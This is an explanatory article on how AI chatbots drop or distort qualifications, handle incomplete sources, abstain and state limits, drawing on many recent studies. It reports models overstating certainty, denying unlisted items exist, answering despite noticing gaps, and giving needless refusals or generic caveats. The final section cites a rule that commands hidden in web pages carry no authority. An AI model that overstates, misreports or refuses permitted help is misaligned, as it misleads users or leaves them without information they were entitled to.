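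Belem and colleagues ran a closer comparison on 500 academic abstracts, with tasks that included summarizing. The five models they tested changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers have not yet checked this version of their judge against human ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest ratio of increases to decreases. In the earlier study, Claude models were the most faithful of the newer ones, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommended them for science summaries, but such recommendations may not hold for later models.

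### Does it help to ask for accuracy?

In the older study, telling models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across those tested this way, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but nobody has tested that explanation.

A more specific request worked better. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their science tasks, one at a time: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and leave the degree of certainty unchanged. Together these cut the distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites. Only the third instruction roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty. That balance improves the average but does little for someone who reads a single answer, because about 40% of the rewrites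 still sounded either more certain or less certain than the original.

The two studies also disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found that greedy decoding cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7, and they recommend it. Belem and colleagues found that it increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making texts sound more certain, which suggests that the most probable wording is often the more confident one.

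The results don't strictly conflict, since one study counted tenses and missing quantities in older models' summaries and the other compared the certainty of newer models' sentences. But a developer who sets the temperature to zero to keep claims narrow could get narrower claims that are also stated with more certainty.

### Local rules and old figures

A source's limits of place and date matter most in questions about rights and public services. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff scored the replies by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The first report from this benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026.

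Many of the replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims on the more sensitive subjects. The weaknesses were mostly in the qualifications. Where rules differ among the UK's four nations, several models presented one nation's rule as if it applied in all of them. Chatbots also gave outdated figures as current, or missed that a policy had changed.

Both mistakes can start from an accurate page, if the model copies a rule or an amount but leaves out the nation or tax year in the heading. If a page omits the territory it covers because its usual readers all live there, the model has no qualification to keep.

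Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots make these mistakes in general. The daily repetition is the more useful part of the design, because a chatbot can answer wrongly one day and correctly the next, and a one-day test would record only one of those answers.

Which?, a British consumer organization, found similar omissions in travel advice. ChatGPT wrote that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them, but only people who travel on a visa need it. Copilot wrote that travellers are "always" entitled to a full refund when an airline cancels or delays a flight. Both replies left out the conditions that apply, and a traveller who trusted Copilot's answer could give up a seat and get no money back.

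### Don't journalists do the same?

Human writers also overstate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which the media overstated around 30% of scientific findings. On this view, AI systems have only inherited the problem from human writing.

Models have done worse than human writers in the comparisons available so far. Belem and colleagues ran their judge on human-written news texts about the same scientific findings, and it detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news-style versions. They caution that the journalists had other goals and more context, so the comparison isn't controlled. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, the experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but those experts were writing for other doctors. University press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate, might have done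 worse.

The defence also applies to only some tasks. Newspaper readers expect a story with an angle, but someone who asks for a paraphrase expects the same claim in other words. The models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences they paraphrased. An AI answer may also rely on a news story that has already lost a qualification, so the model's rewriting adds to the journalist's. And one AI system reaches far more people than one reporter. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews.

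Journalism may still be part of the cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often adopted phrases typical of science reporting, such as "Researchers have discovered", and models may have learned that style from their training texts. Belem and colleagues also considered whether models strengthen claims they already believe, but found no meaningful link between a model's view of a claim and whether it strengthened or weakened it. Another possible cause is that people who rate answers during training reward confident ones. None of the experiments establishes which explanation is right.

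### When does an omission mislead?

A summary has to leave something out, so a missing qualification can't count as a fault in itself. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, express the trade-off as a formula for the value of a summary of length $L$:

$$V(L) = \frac{R(L)\,U(L)}{C(L)}$$

A summary can be judged by how much of the source a reader can reconstruct from it, how much attention it takes to read, and whether the reader can act on it. Shortening a text saves attention, but the summary stays useful only while it includes the conditions under which its claims hold. Once those are cut, its usefulness drops sharply. This is a way of thinking about the problem, not a measurement. The point at which the drop happens depends on the reader and the question, so no standard length is safe for everyone.

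An omission misleads if restoring the missing words would change what the reader could reasonably conclude or do about the question they asked. The same omission can therefore mislead one reader but not another.

| Missing words | Reader | Does the omission mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| "In England" | A patient in Leeds asks whether the NHS charges for prescriptions | No |
| "In England" | A patient in Cardiff asks the same question | Yes |
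| "over 26 weeks" | A researcher is deciding whether to read the dulaglutide trial | No |
| "over 26 weeks" | A parent asks whether dulaglutide will work for years | Yes |

By this standard, many of the changes counted by Belem and colleagues and by Peters and Chin-Yee are harmless, including the switch from "was associated" to "is associated" in the surgery example. Their rates therefore measure how often models alter qualifications. The share of readers who would draw a wrong conclusion is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

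A system often doesn't know who is asking. If the patient never mentions a city, the test has to cover everyone who might plausibly ask, and the answer should keep "in England" because many of them could live elsewhere. Brevity is a weak reason to drop it, since many lost qualifications are only a word or two long, and "did not" takes up no more room than "does not". Belem and colleagues found that differences in length did not fully explain the distortion.

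Spitale and Germani offer a stronger defence, that without an imperfect summary people would often read nothing at all. They cite a study in which ten physicians judged models' summaries of clinical texts to be as good as experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Those physicians had the background to interpret what they read. For the researcher in the table, too, a summary without the 26 weeks is better than nothing. For the parent it may be worse than nothing, because someone with a confident answer may not realise they still need to ask a doctor.

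A link to the source helps if it leads to the relevant passage and the reader has a reason to open it. Readers have little reason to open it when the sentence they are reading is fluent and unqualified. Spitale and Germani are more hopeful about links because readers can use them to recover the missing conditions, but that works best for readers who already suspect something is missing.

The test applies to whole claims as well as single words. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical summaries, separately measures whether a rewrite keeps a diagnosis and whether it keeps the original degree of doubt. If a report mentions "possible pneumonia", a summary that leaves it out could stop the next doctor from checking, and one that changes it to "pneumonia" could lead to unnecessary treatment.

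An omission that is harmless today can also mislead later. The researcher might save the short summary of the dulaglutide trial and, a year later, paste it into a treatment guideline, where the 26 weeks matter. Spitale and Germani predict that this will happen, though nobody has yet tracked an AI summary from its first use to its last. Human authors have done something similar. In a network of papers that cited one another about a single claim, they repeated findings without their conditions until hypotheses were treated as facts, and the distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

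## What do models do when the sources leave the question open?

A vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a question like this to show when a model should abstain, or decline to give a definite answer. No document contains the dose, because it depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

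A missing fact is one of four reasons a system may have no supported answer. The four reasons can look the same from the retrieved passages alone, but each calls for a different reply.

| Why there is no answer | Example | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits a fact | How much prednisone should the dog get? | Ask for her weight, or give the rule of 5 mg per kilogram |
| Experts or authorities disagree | Should healthy adults in Prague have their vitamin D level tested? | Report each position, who holds it and why |
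| Nobody knows | What is the best vitamin D dose for an 80-year-old? | State that the question is open, and give what is known, such as the doses used in trials |
| The answer exists but the search missed it | Is the library open on the public holiday, if the search found only a business directory? | Search again, or tell the user where to look |

A model that misjudges why the sources leave a question open misleads the user, even if its reply sounds suitably cautious. A library visitor who reads that the opening hours are uncertain may not think to check the library's website, and a dog owner who reads that vets disagree about the dose may stop trusting a clear prescription.

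It helps to ask what would settle each question. The owner can settle the first by weighing the dog, and a better search can settle the last. A failed search can't establish that nobody knows the answer. A competent source saying that nobody knows is better evidence, such as the Endocrine Society's 2024 panel on the best dose for people aged 75 and over.

Models sometimes endorse an outdated claim without opening the page that has the answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on 50 outdated claims about sport. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the relevant Wikipedia page in a list of search results, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening any page. It never endorsed the claim when the page was in its prompt. GPT-OSS-20B endorsed the claim in 11 of 47 cases when it had to find the page, and in 1 of 50 when the page was in its prompt.

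### When is silence evidence?

Suppose somebody wants to know whether the maker of their pressure cooker has recalled it, and a search finds no recall. Let the chance of a recall be 20% before the search, and let $c$ be the search's coverage, the share of recalls it would find. If there is a recall, the search misses it with probability $1-c$. If there is none, the search always comes up empty. Bayes' rule then gives

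$$P(\text{recall} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-c)}{0.2\,(1-c) + 0.8}$$

| Where the user found nothing | Coverage | Chance of a recall |
|---|---|---|
| A register that lists 95% of recalls | 95% | 1.2% |
| A web search that covers 30% of them | 30% | 14.9% |
| Three independent searches of that kind | 66% | 7.9% |
| A register of car recalls | 0% | 20% |

"Almost certainly not" is a fair answer after the register search. The single web search still leaves about a 15% chance of a recall, so answering "there is no recall" would be reckless. Running three searches lowers that chance only if one can find what another misses. If all three use the same index, the chance stays at about 15%.

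Coverage depends on both the register and the search. If the register lists 95% of recalls but the system finds a listed recall only 80% of the time, perhaps because the two write the model number differently, then coverage is 76% and the chance of a recall is 5.7%.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models take coverage into account. In one example, a user asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and no title on the list contains it. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. A model can justify answering "no" only if the source is complete and its scope includes everything the question asks about.

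The researchers wrote 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair had the same question and listed facts and differed only in coverage. They tested three small models on these pairs, first without guidance and then with the rule and a request to reason step by step.

| | Wrong "no": no guidance | Wrong "no": rule and reasoning | Wrong "unknown": no guidance | Wrong "unknown": rule and reasoning |
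|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 27.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 24.8% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The rule helped, but much less when the models had to infer how complete a source was from the type of source. In these cases, even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models recognized an incomplete source only 7% to 22% of the time. This matters for web search because a page of results seldom includes a notice of what it leaves out.

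The test is stricter than the standards people use in everyday life. A register that lists 95% of recalls is incomplete, so the test's correct label is "unknown", even though the chance of a recall is only 1.2%. A chatbot can give a better answer than either label by naming the register and saying how complete it is.

### Denying what the documents don't mention

Some models go further and say that something missing from their documents doesn't exist. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave 27 models a copy of the wiki for the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on March 31, 2025, and asked them 300 questions about later additions to the game. One was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognized item, so it would provide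 0 points.

The old wiki covers nothing added after March 2025, so it gives no evidence about whether a later item exists. Thakur and colleagues counted a reply as a correct abstention only if the model admitted to lacking the information and neither denied that the item existed nor guessed. They also asked 700 questions whose answers are in the old wiki.

| | No documents | One search | Up to two further searches |
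|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The last column complicates the advice to search again. Further searches hardly improved accuracy, and they made models more likely to answer questions they should have declined. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra searches or the extra text caused the change. But a system that searches again needs to judge whether the new passages are about what the user asked, as well as whether they look relevant.

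The prompt didn't mention that the game might contain items newer than the wiki. That warning might prevent many of the denials, but nobody has tested it here. An empty search can be useful when the thing being searched for really doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on made-up concepts, notes that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because they find no matches.

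### Sufficient context

Before 2024, researchers often judged retrieved passages by their relevance, which can mean anything from containing the answer to being on the same subject. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a more precise test, in which the context $C$ is sufficient for a question $Q$ if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

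The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can apply it before replying, but a false web page can count as sufficient. On 115 difficult examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels 93% of the time. The label also puts incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory passages in one category, so a system can use it to detect that something is wrong but not to choose which of the four replies to give.

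When the context was insufficient to answer a question, the leading models of 2024 often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Blocking every answer that lacked sufficient context would have prevented these errors, but it would also have removed many correct answers. The models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions, because they remembered the missing fact, inferred it or guessed correctly.

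Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. They fed both into a simple statistical model that predicted errors, and the system abstained when the predicted risk passed a chosen threshold. Among the answers the system did give, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. A developer can set a strict threshold for medical questions and a looser one elsewhere.

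An abstention rate seems to mean little unless one knows how many of the questions were answerable. When the 2024 models received documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, which seems to contradict the *Minecraft* study. But these questions had answers, and the documents often contained them, so part of the fall was an improvement. Thakur and colleagues measured correct abstention only on questions that neither the documents nor the model's memory should have been able to answer.

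### Does reasoning make models abstain less?

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled the broadest test of abstention, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions came from existing collections. The researchers made others by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They sorted the questions into six types, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

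| Type | Example | Closest reason for having no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? | Nobody knows |
| Subjective | Is tea better than coffee? | People disagree |
| Stale | Who won yesterday's match? | The answer exists, but the model's memory is too old |
| Underspecified context | How long did the journey take, if the problem gives only the distance? | A fact is missing |
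| Underspecified intent | When did the bridge open? | A fact is missing (which bridge) |
| False premise | Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize? | None of the four, since the question itself contains a mistake |

The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They counted a reply as abstaining if it expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. Another model labeled the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

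Models' scores for abstaining ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about well-known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects such training covers. The models often invented the missing detail and then gave a definite answer based on it. When the researchers let one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

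This is probably because this training rewards right answers, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer. In a separate series of models whose training stages were all public, abstention mostly improved until the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, and later evidence is mixed. In the *Minecraft* study, 13 newer models let users switch reasoning on or off. Without documents, switching it on significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of them and raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became claims that the item didn't exist, and the pattern changed when the researchers counted those claims as abstentions. With documents, the effect varied by model.

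Models released in 2026 differ widely in how often they abstain, so "reasoning models don't abstain" is no longer a fair summary. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. All the models were set to reason at length. The researchers then replaced the correct option with another wrong one and asked again. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

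| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Right when it answered, correct option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a mistake, because a correct option was available. That seems harsh, since a model that has never seen the Arctic study may have good reason to decline. Astra's record supports this, because the answers it gave were right far more often than Sol's.

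Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average across the eight models, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Even Astra then chose a wrong option a quarter of the time. A model can therefore be good at declining questions it can't answer but poor at noticing that every option is wrong. Language models wrote and checked the questions, with no review by Arctic experts, so some of the "correct" options may be wrong.

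### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues had noticed that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens. One of their problems is to find how many slices of a pizza remain after Jenny gives a third of it to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. It can't be solved without knowing how many slices the pizza had.

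The models described as frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete questions, although they did well on complete ones. The lowest figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, so it is weak evidence about the best commercial systems.

For the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, Gu and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the missing information. The DeepSeek model's reasoning mentioned the gap in 45.3% of cases. The model abstained in 18.6% of all cases and answered anyway in 26.7%. In the remaining 54.7%, its reasoning never mentioned the gap. Qwen3 mentioned the gap but answered anyway in 31.8% of cases, and never mentioned it in 47.1%. If the models abstained whenever their reasoning mentioned the gap, they would do much better, but they would still answer about half of the questions they should decline.

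The researchers' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists the information given and what it must find, checks whether anything is missing, and then writes either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and tell the user what is missing.

The model first learned this format from 1,091 examples. In a second stage, it practised on complete and incomplete questions and received rewards for keeping to the format, for acting on its own verdict and for the result:

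| Question | Reply | Reward for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Declines | 1 |
| Incomplete | Answers | 0 |
| Complete | Right answer | 1 |
| Complete | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Complete | Declines | −1 |

A small further adjustment favoured shorter reasoning when the model wrongly answered an incomplete question, and longer reasoning when it failed on a complete one. The next table compares the result with two simpler remedies: a prompt to check for missing information first, and ordinary reinforcement learning with only the rewards above.

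| | DeepSeek: noticed gap | Abstained | Right on complete questions | Qwen3: noticed gap | Abstained | Right on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

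With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. Their replies to incomplete questions also shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. For Qwen3, though, the prompt alone provided most of the benefit, leading it to detect gaps about as often as the training did. The trained model still failed to detect the gap in more than a quarter of the incomplete questions.

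The models also scored about four to five points lower on complete questions, mostly because they now declined some they could have answered. Gu and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile in medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal. It might not be worthwhile for a homework helper.

The rewards also limit what the method can teach. On a question with no missing facts, declining scores worse than a wrong answer. This stops the model from refusing everything, but it also means that guessing on a hard question scores better than admitting ignorance. The method therefore targets questions with a missing fact and doesn't train the model to report disagreement among experts.

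### Why gaps are hard to notice

Language models seem to find it harder to notice what is missing from a text than to find what is there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The F1 score is high only if a model names most of the missing items and few others.

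| Model (2025) | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

These models are old now, and their scores are less instructive than the comparison with insertions. When the researchers added stray lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

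Fu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model looks up earlier text. Each token in the context has a key, a list of numbers that lets the model find it. A deleted line has no key, so the model has nothing to find. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker at each deletion, which supports this explanation. But the marker also makes the task easier for other reasons, so the result isn't proof.

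An AI system answering from search results has a harder task than this, because it has no complete original to compare them with and must work out from the question which facts the answer needs. The first step of Judge-Then-Solve may help because listing what the question needs gives the model something to compare the sources with.

Checking one fact at a time seems to help in medicine too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a consultation in which an important examination finding came up twice. Researchers removed the finding from the clinical note, but an AI judge still approved the note. A procedure that checked each fact individually identified the missing finding.

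### Data voids

Some open questions look settled because one side wrote nearly all the available text. Such a topic is called a data void. It has few reliable pages, and most of the others come from parties with an interest in the answer. The satirical article about eating rocks filled a data void by accident, but a propaganda network can do it deliberately by publishing a false story on dozens of sites before anyone has investigated it.

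Such sites count as one source, however many there are. The absence of a rebuttal is also misleading here. If fact-checkers rebut only 10% of false stories within a day, and never rebut true ones, then finding no rebuttal on the first day raises the odds that a story is true by just 11%.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, reports an experiment on stories of this kind. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

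The chatbots debunked the stories roughly three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results also debunked most of the stories, but they failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries were usually right, while Bing's usually weren't.

The standard for this comparison was lenient on both sides. A chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. One good link was enough for a search engine to pass, even though a user might never click on it. So the chatbots' lead probably isn't due to a stricter test for search engines.

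The experiment is a less direct test of data voids because NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, so none had gone unchecked. It also used only 30 questions, and Google objected that such queries are rare. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, provides more direct evidence, which NPR also describes. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

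A good reply can point out that reliable information is missing. When asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Readers then know why the numbers deserve little trust, even though no reliable figure is available.

Meta AI did less well when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, after presenting the story as the magazine's reporting.

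## How should an answer state its limits?

Meta AI's reply about the Ukrainian soldiers stated a limit, but anyone who stopped after five paragraphs would have missed it. Where a limit appears matters as much as whether it appears, but the first decision is what kind of reply to give.

### Six response acts

Taranukhin and Shwartz distinguish six things that a reply to a legal question can do. The same acts fit questions in other fields.

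| Act | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The sources support the claim in the user's own case | "The library is closed on the holiday", from the library's own notice |
| Narrow | The sources support only part of what the user asked for | "The dose is 5 mg per kilogram", for a dog of unknown weight |
| Ask | A missing fact would change the answer | "Which country do you rent in?" |
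| Warn | The user could easily make a harmful mistake | "If no federal agency is a party, you have only 30 days to appeal" |
| Correct | The question contains a mistake | "Justice Ginsburg did not dissent. She joined the majority" |
| Abstain | The sources support no useful claim on the point | "Nobody has established the best vitamin D dose for an 80-year-old" |

Kirichenko and colleagues counted asking and correcting as forms of abstention, which made sense for a test of whether models avoid unsupported answers. Users need a finer distinction, because a tenant who reads that their question has no answer will probably give up, even if they could have had an answer one message later by being asked for their country.

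Most good replies combine several acts. In one of Taranukhin and Shwartz's examples, a tenant asks how many days they have to file a claim against a landlord who won't repair the heating. The recommended reply explains what the deadline depends on, offers to describe the usual steps for requesting repairs, and asks where the tenant lives and when they gave notice. It abstains only on the deadline itself. If a question rests on a mistaken premise, the reply should correct it first, because the rest won't make sense to someone who still believes it.

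To grade such mixtures, Taranukhin and Shwartz compare the acts in a reply with the acts an expert would want. Suppose the ideal reply would narrow, ask and warn, but the system's reply answers and asks. One act matches, one is surplus and two are missing, so the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1}{2 \times 1 + 1 + 2} = 0.4$$

The score is zero if the reply presents an unsupported deadline as settled law, however sensible its questions and warnings are. A complete refusal can earn only limited credit when a narrower answer was available.

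The choice between asking and narrowing depends largely on how many answers are possible. If there are two or three, the system can give them all with their conditions, which saves the user a message. Rules on rent increases differ among so many countries and regions that asking is better. Some systems, such as those that write summaries above search results, can't wait for the user to reply, so they have to give the conditions or at least name the missing fact.

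### What should a statement of limits contain?

A useful statement of limits can name up to five things. The right-hand column of the table shows parts of an invented reply about whether a healthy adult in Prague should have their vitamin D level tested.

| What to name | Example |
|---|---|
| The place and date covered | "This covers Central European guidelines from 2023 and the Endocrine Society's from 2024" |
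| The assumption made | "I'm assuming you have no condition that affects vitamin D" |
| The disagreement, and who holds each side | "The Central European experts favour testing, and the Endocrine Society advises against routine tests" |
| What the system looked for and did not find | "I looked for advice from the Czech health ministry and found none" |
| What would change the answer | "A gastric bypass would be a reason to ask your doctor about a test" |

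Including all five in every reply would be tedious. A reply should state a limit if leaving it out would change what the reader could reasonably conclude or do. The same test applies to a source's own qualifications. Here, the reply should mention the failed search because a Czech reader might otherwise assume that the answer included the ministry's view. A reply about when the Titanic sailed would not need to mention it.

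A stated limit is more likely to be useful if it could be false. "AI can make mistakes" is true of every reply, so it doesn't help the reader tell which claim to check. But if an answer includes "I'm assuming you have no condition that affects vitamin D," a reader who has one knows the advice isn't for them.

A limit is also clearest next to the claim it limits. Readers are less likely to misread "In England, many adults pay" than "many adults pay" with a note on regional variation three paragraphs later.

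Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest that a system keep a fuller record, which they call a warrant card. It lists the place and date assumed in the reply and each claim that could affect the user's decisions, along with the claim's source and how well the source supports it. A lawyer might want the whole card as a table, while a member of the public would get a sentence or two on what the system has assumed, what is known and what to confirm locally.

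### Are prescriptions free in the UK?

England is the only UK nation that charges for NHS prescriptions. Patients there pay for each item unless they are exempt. The exemptions cover children under 16, 16- to 18-year-olds in full-time education, people aged 60 or over and some people on low incomes. They also cover people who hold a certificate because they are pregnant, have recently had a baby or have a listed medical condition.

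The table shows how five replies would serve a patient in Cardiff and a 40-year-old in Leeds with no exemption when both ask the question without saying where they live.

| Reply | Patient in Cardiff | 40-year-old in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, NHS prescriptions are free." | Correct | Faces an unexpected charge at the pharmacy |
| "No, the NHS charges for each item." | May put off collecting a free medicine | Correct |
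| "Yes, they are free, but rules may change, so please consult a professional." | Correct, with a needless errand | Faces the same charge, with no hint that location matters |
| "I can't advise on healthcare costs." | Learns nothing | Learns nothing |
| "They're free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In England, most adults under 60 pay for each item unless they have an exemption, for example for pregnancy, low income or certain medical conditions." | Correct | Correct, with a reason to check for an exemption |

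The generic disclaimer in the third reply barely helps the reader. It warns that the information may change over time, when the problem is that it varies by place, and it refers the reader to a professional without saying what to ask. The refusal avoids a false statement but withholds facts that any pharmacist could quickly give.

The last reply gives one answer for three nations and a narrower one for the fourth, which implicitly corrects the question's assumption that a single rule covers the whole UK. It doesn't ask where the user lives, because both cases fit in two sentences. It also doesn't report any disagreement or failed search, because there was none.

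The reply still leaves out that someone who lives in Wales but has a GP in England needs an entitlement card to get free prescriptions from a Welsh pharmacy. Almost no one else needs that detail, so it belongs in the reply only if the user mentions living near the border. The reply also leaves out the amount of the English charge, which would need a date because the government reviews the charge regularly.

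### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, and revised it on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that five values now organize the document, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

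An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has more detailed guidance relevant to conflicting sources. On factual questions, models should use reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On contested topics, they should describe the significant views and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. The passage gives no rule for cases where acceptance and evidence diverge, as they did for the vitamin D blood-level target. A model that judged acceptance by the number of web pages would also judge it poorly in a data void.

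The same document treats it as a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. The rule covers only deliberate omissions, so a model that drops "in England" by accident hasn't lied, but the reader in Cardiff is still misled.

OpenAI also warns against too many caveats. When no valid opposing view exists, the model should answer plainly. For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should reply "yes, of course." A reply that begins by calling this a complex question with many perspectives violates the guideline.

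The 2025 document's guidance on retrieved material is mainly about instructions. Text from web pages and other tools has "no authority", so a model should ignore a command hidden in a page unless somebody with the right to give instructions has delegated that right. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when this fits what the user wants. For example, a user might ask an agent to follow the installation steps on a certain page. Authority to direct the model is separate from a source's standing to settle a question. A statute determines how much notice a landlord must give, even though it has no authority to direct a chatbot.

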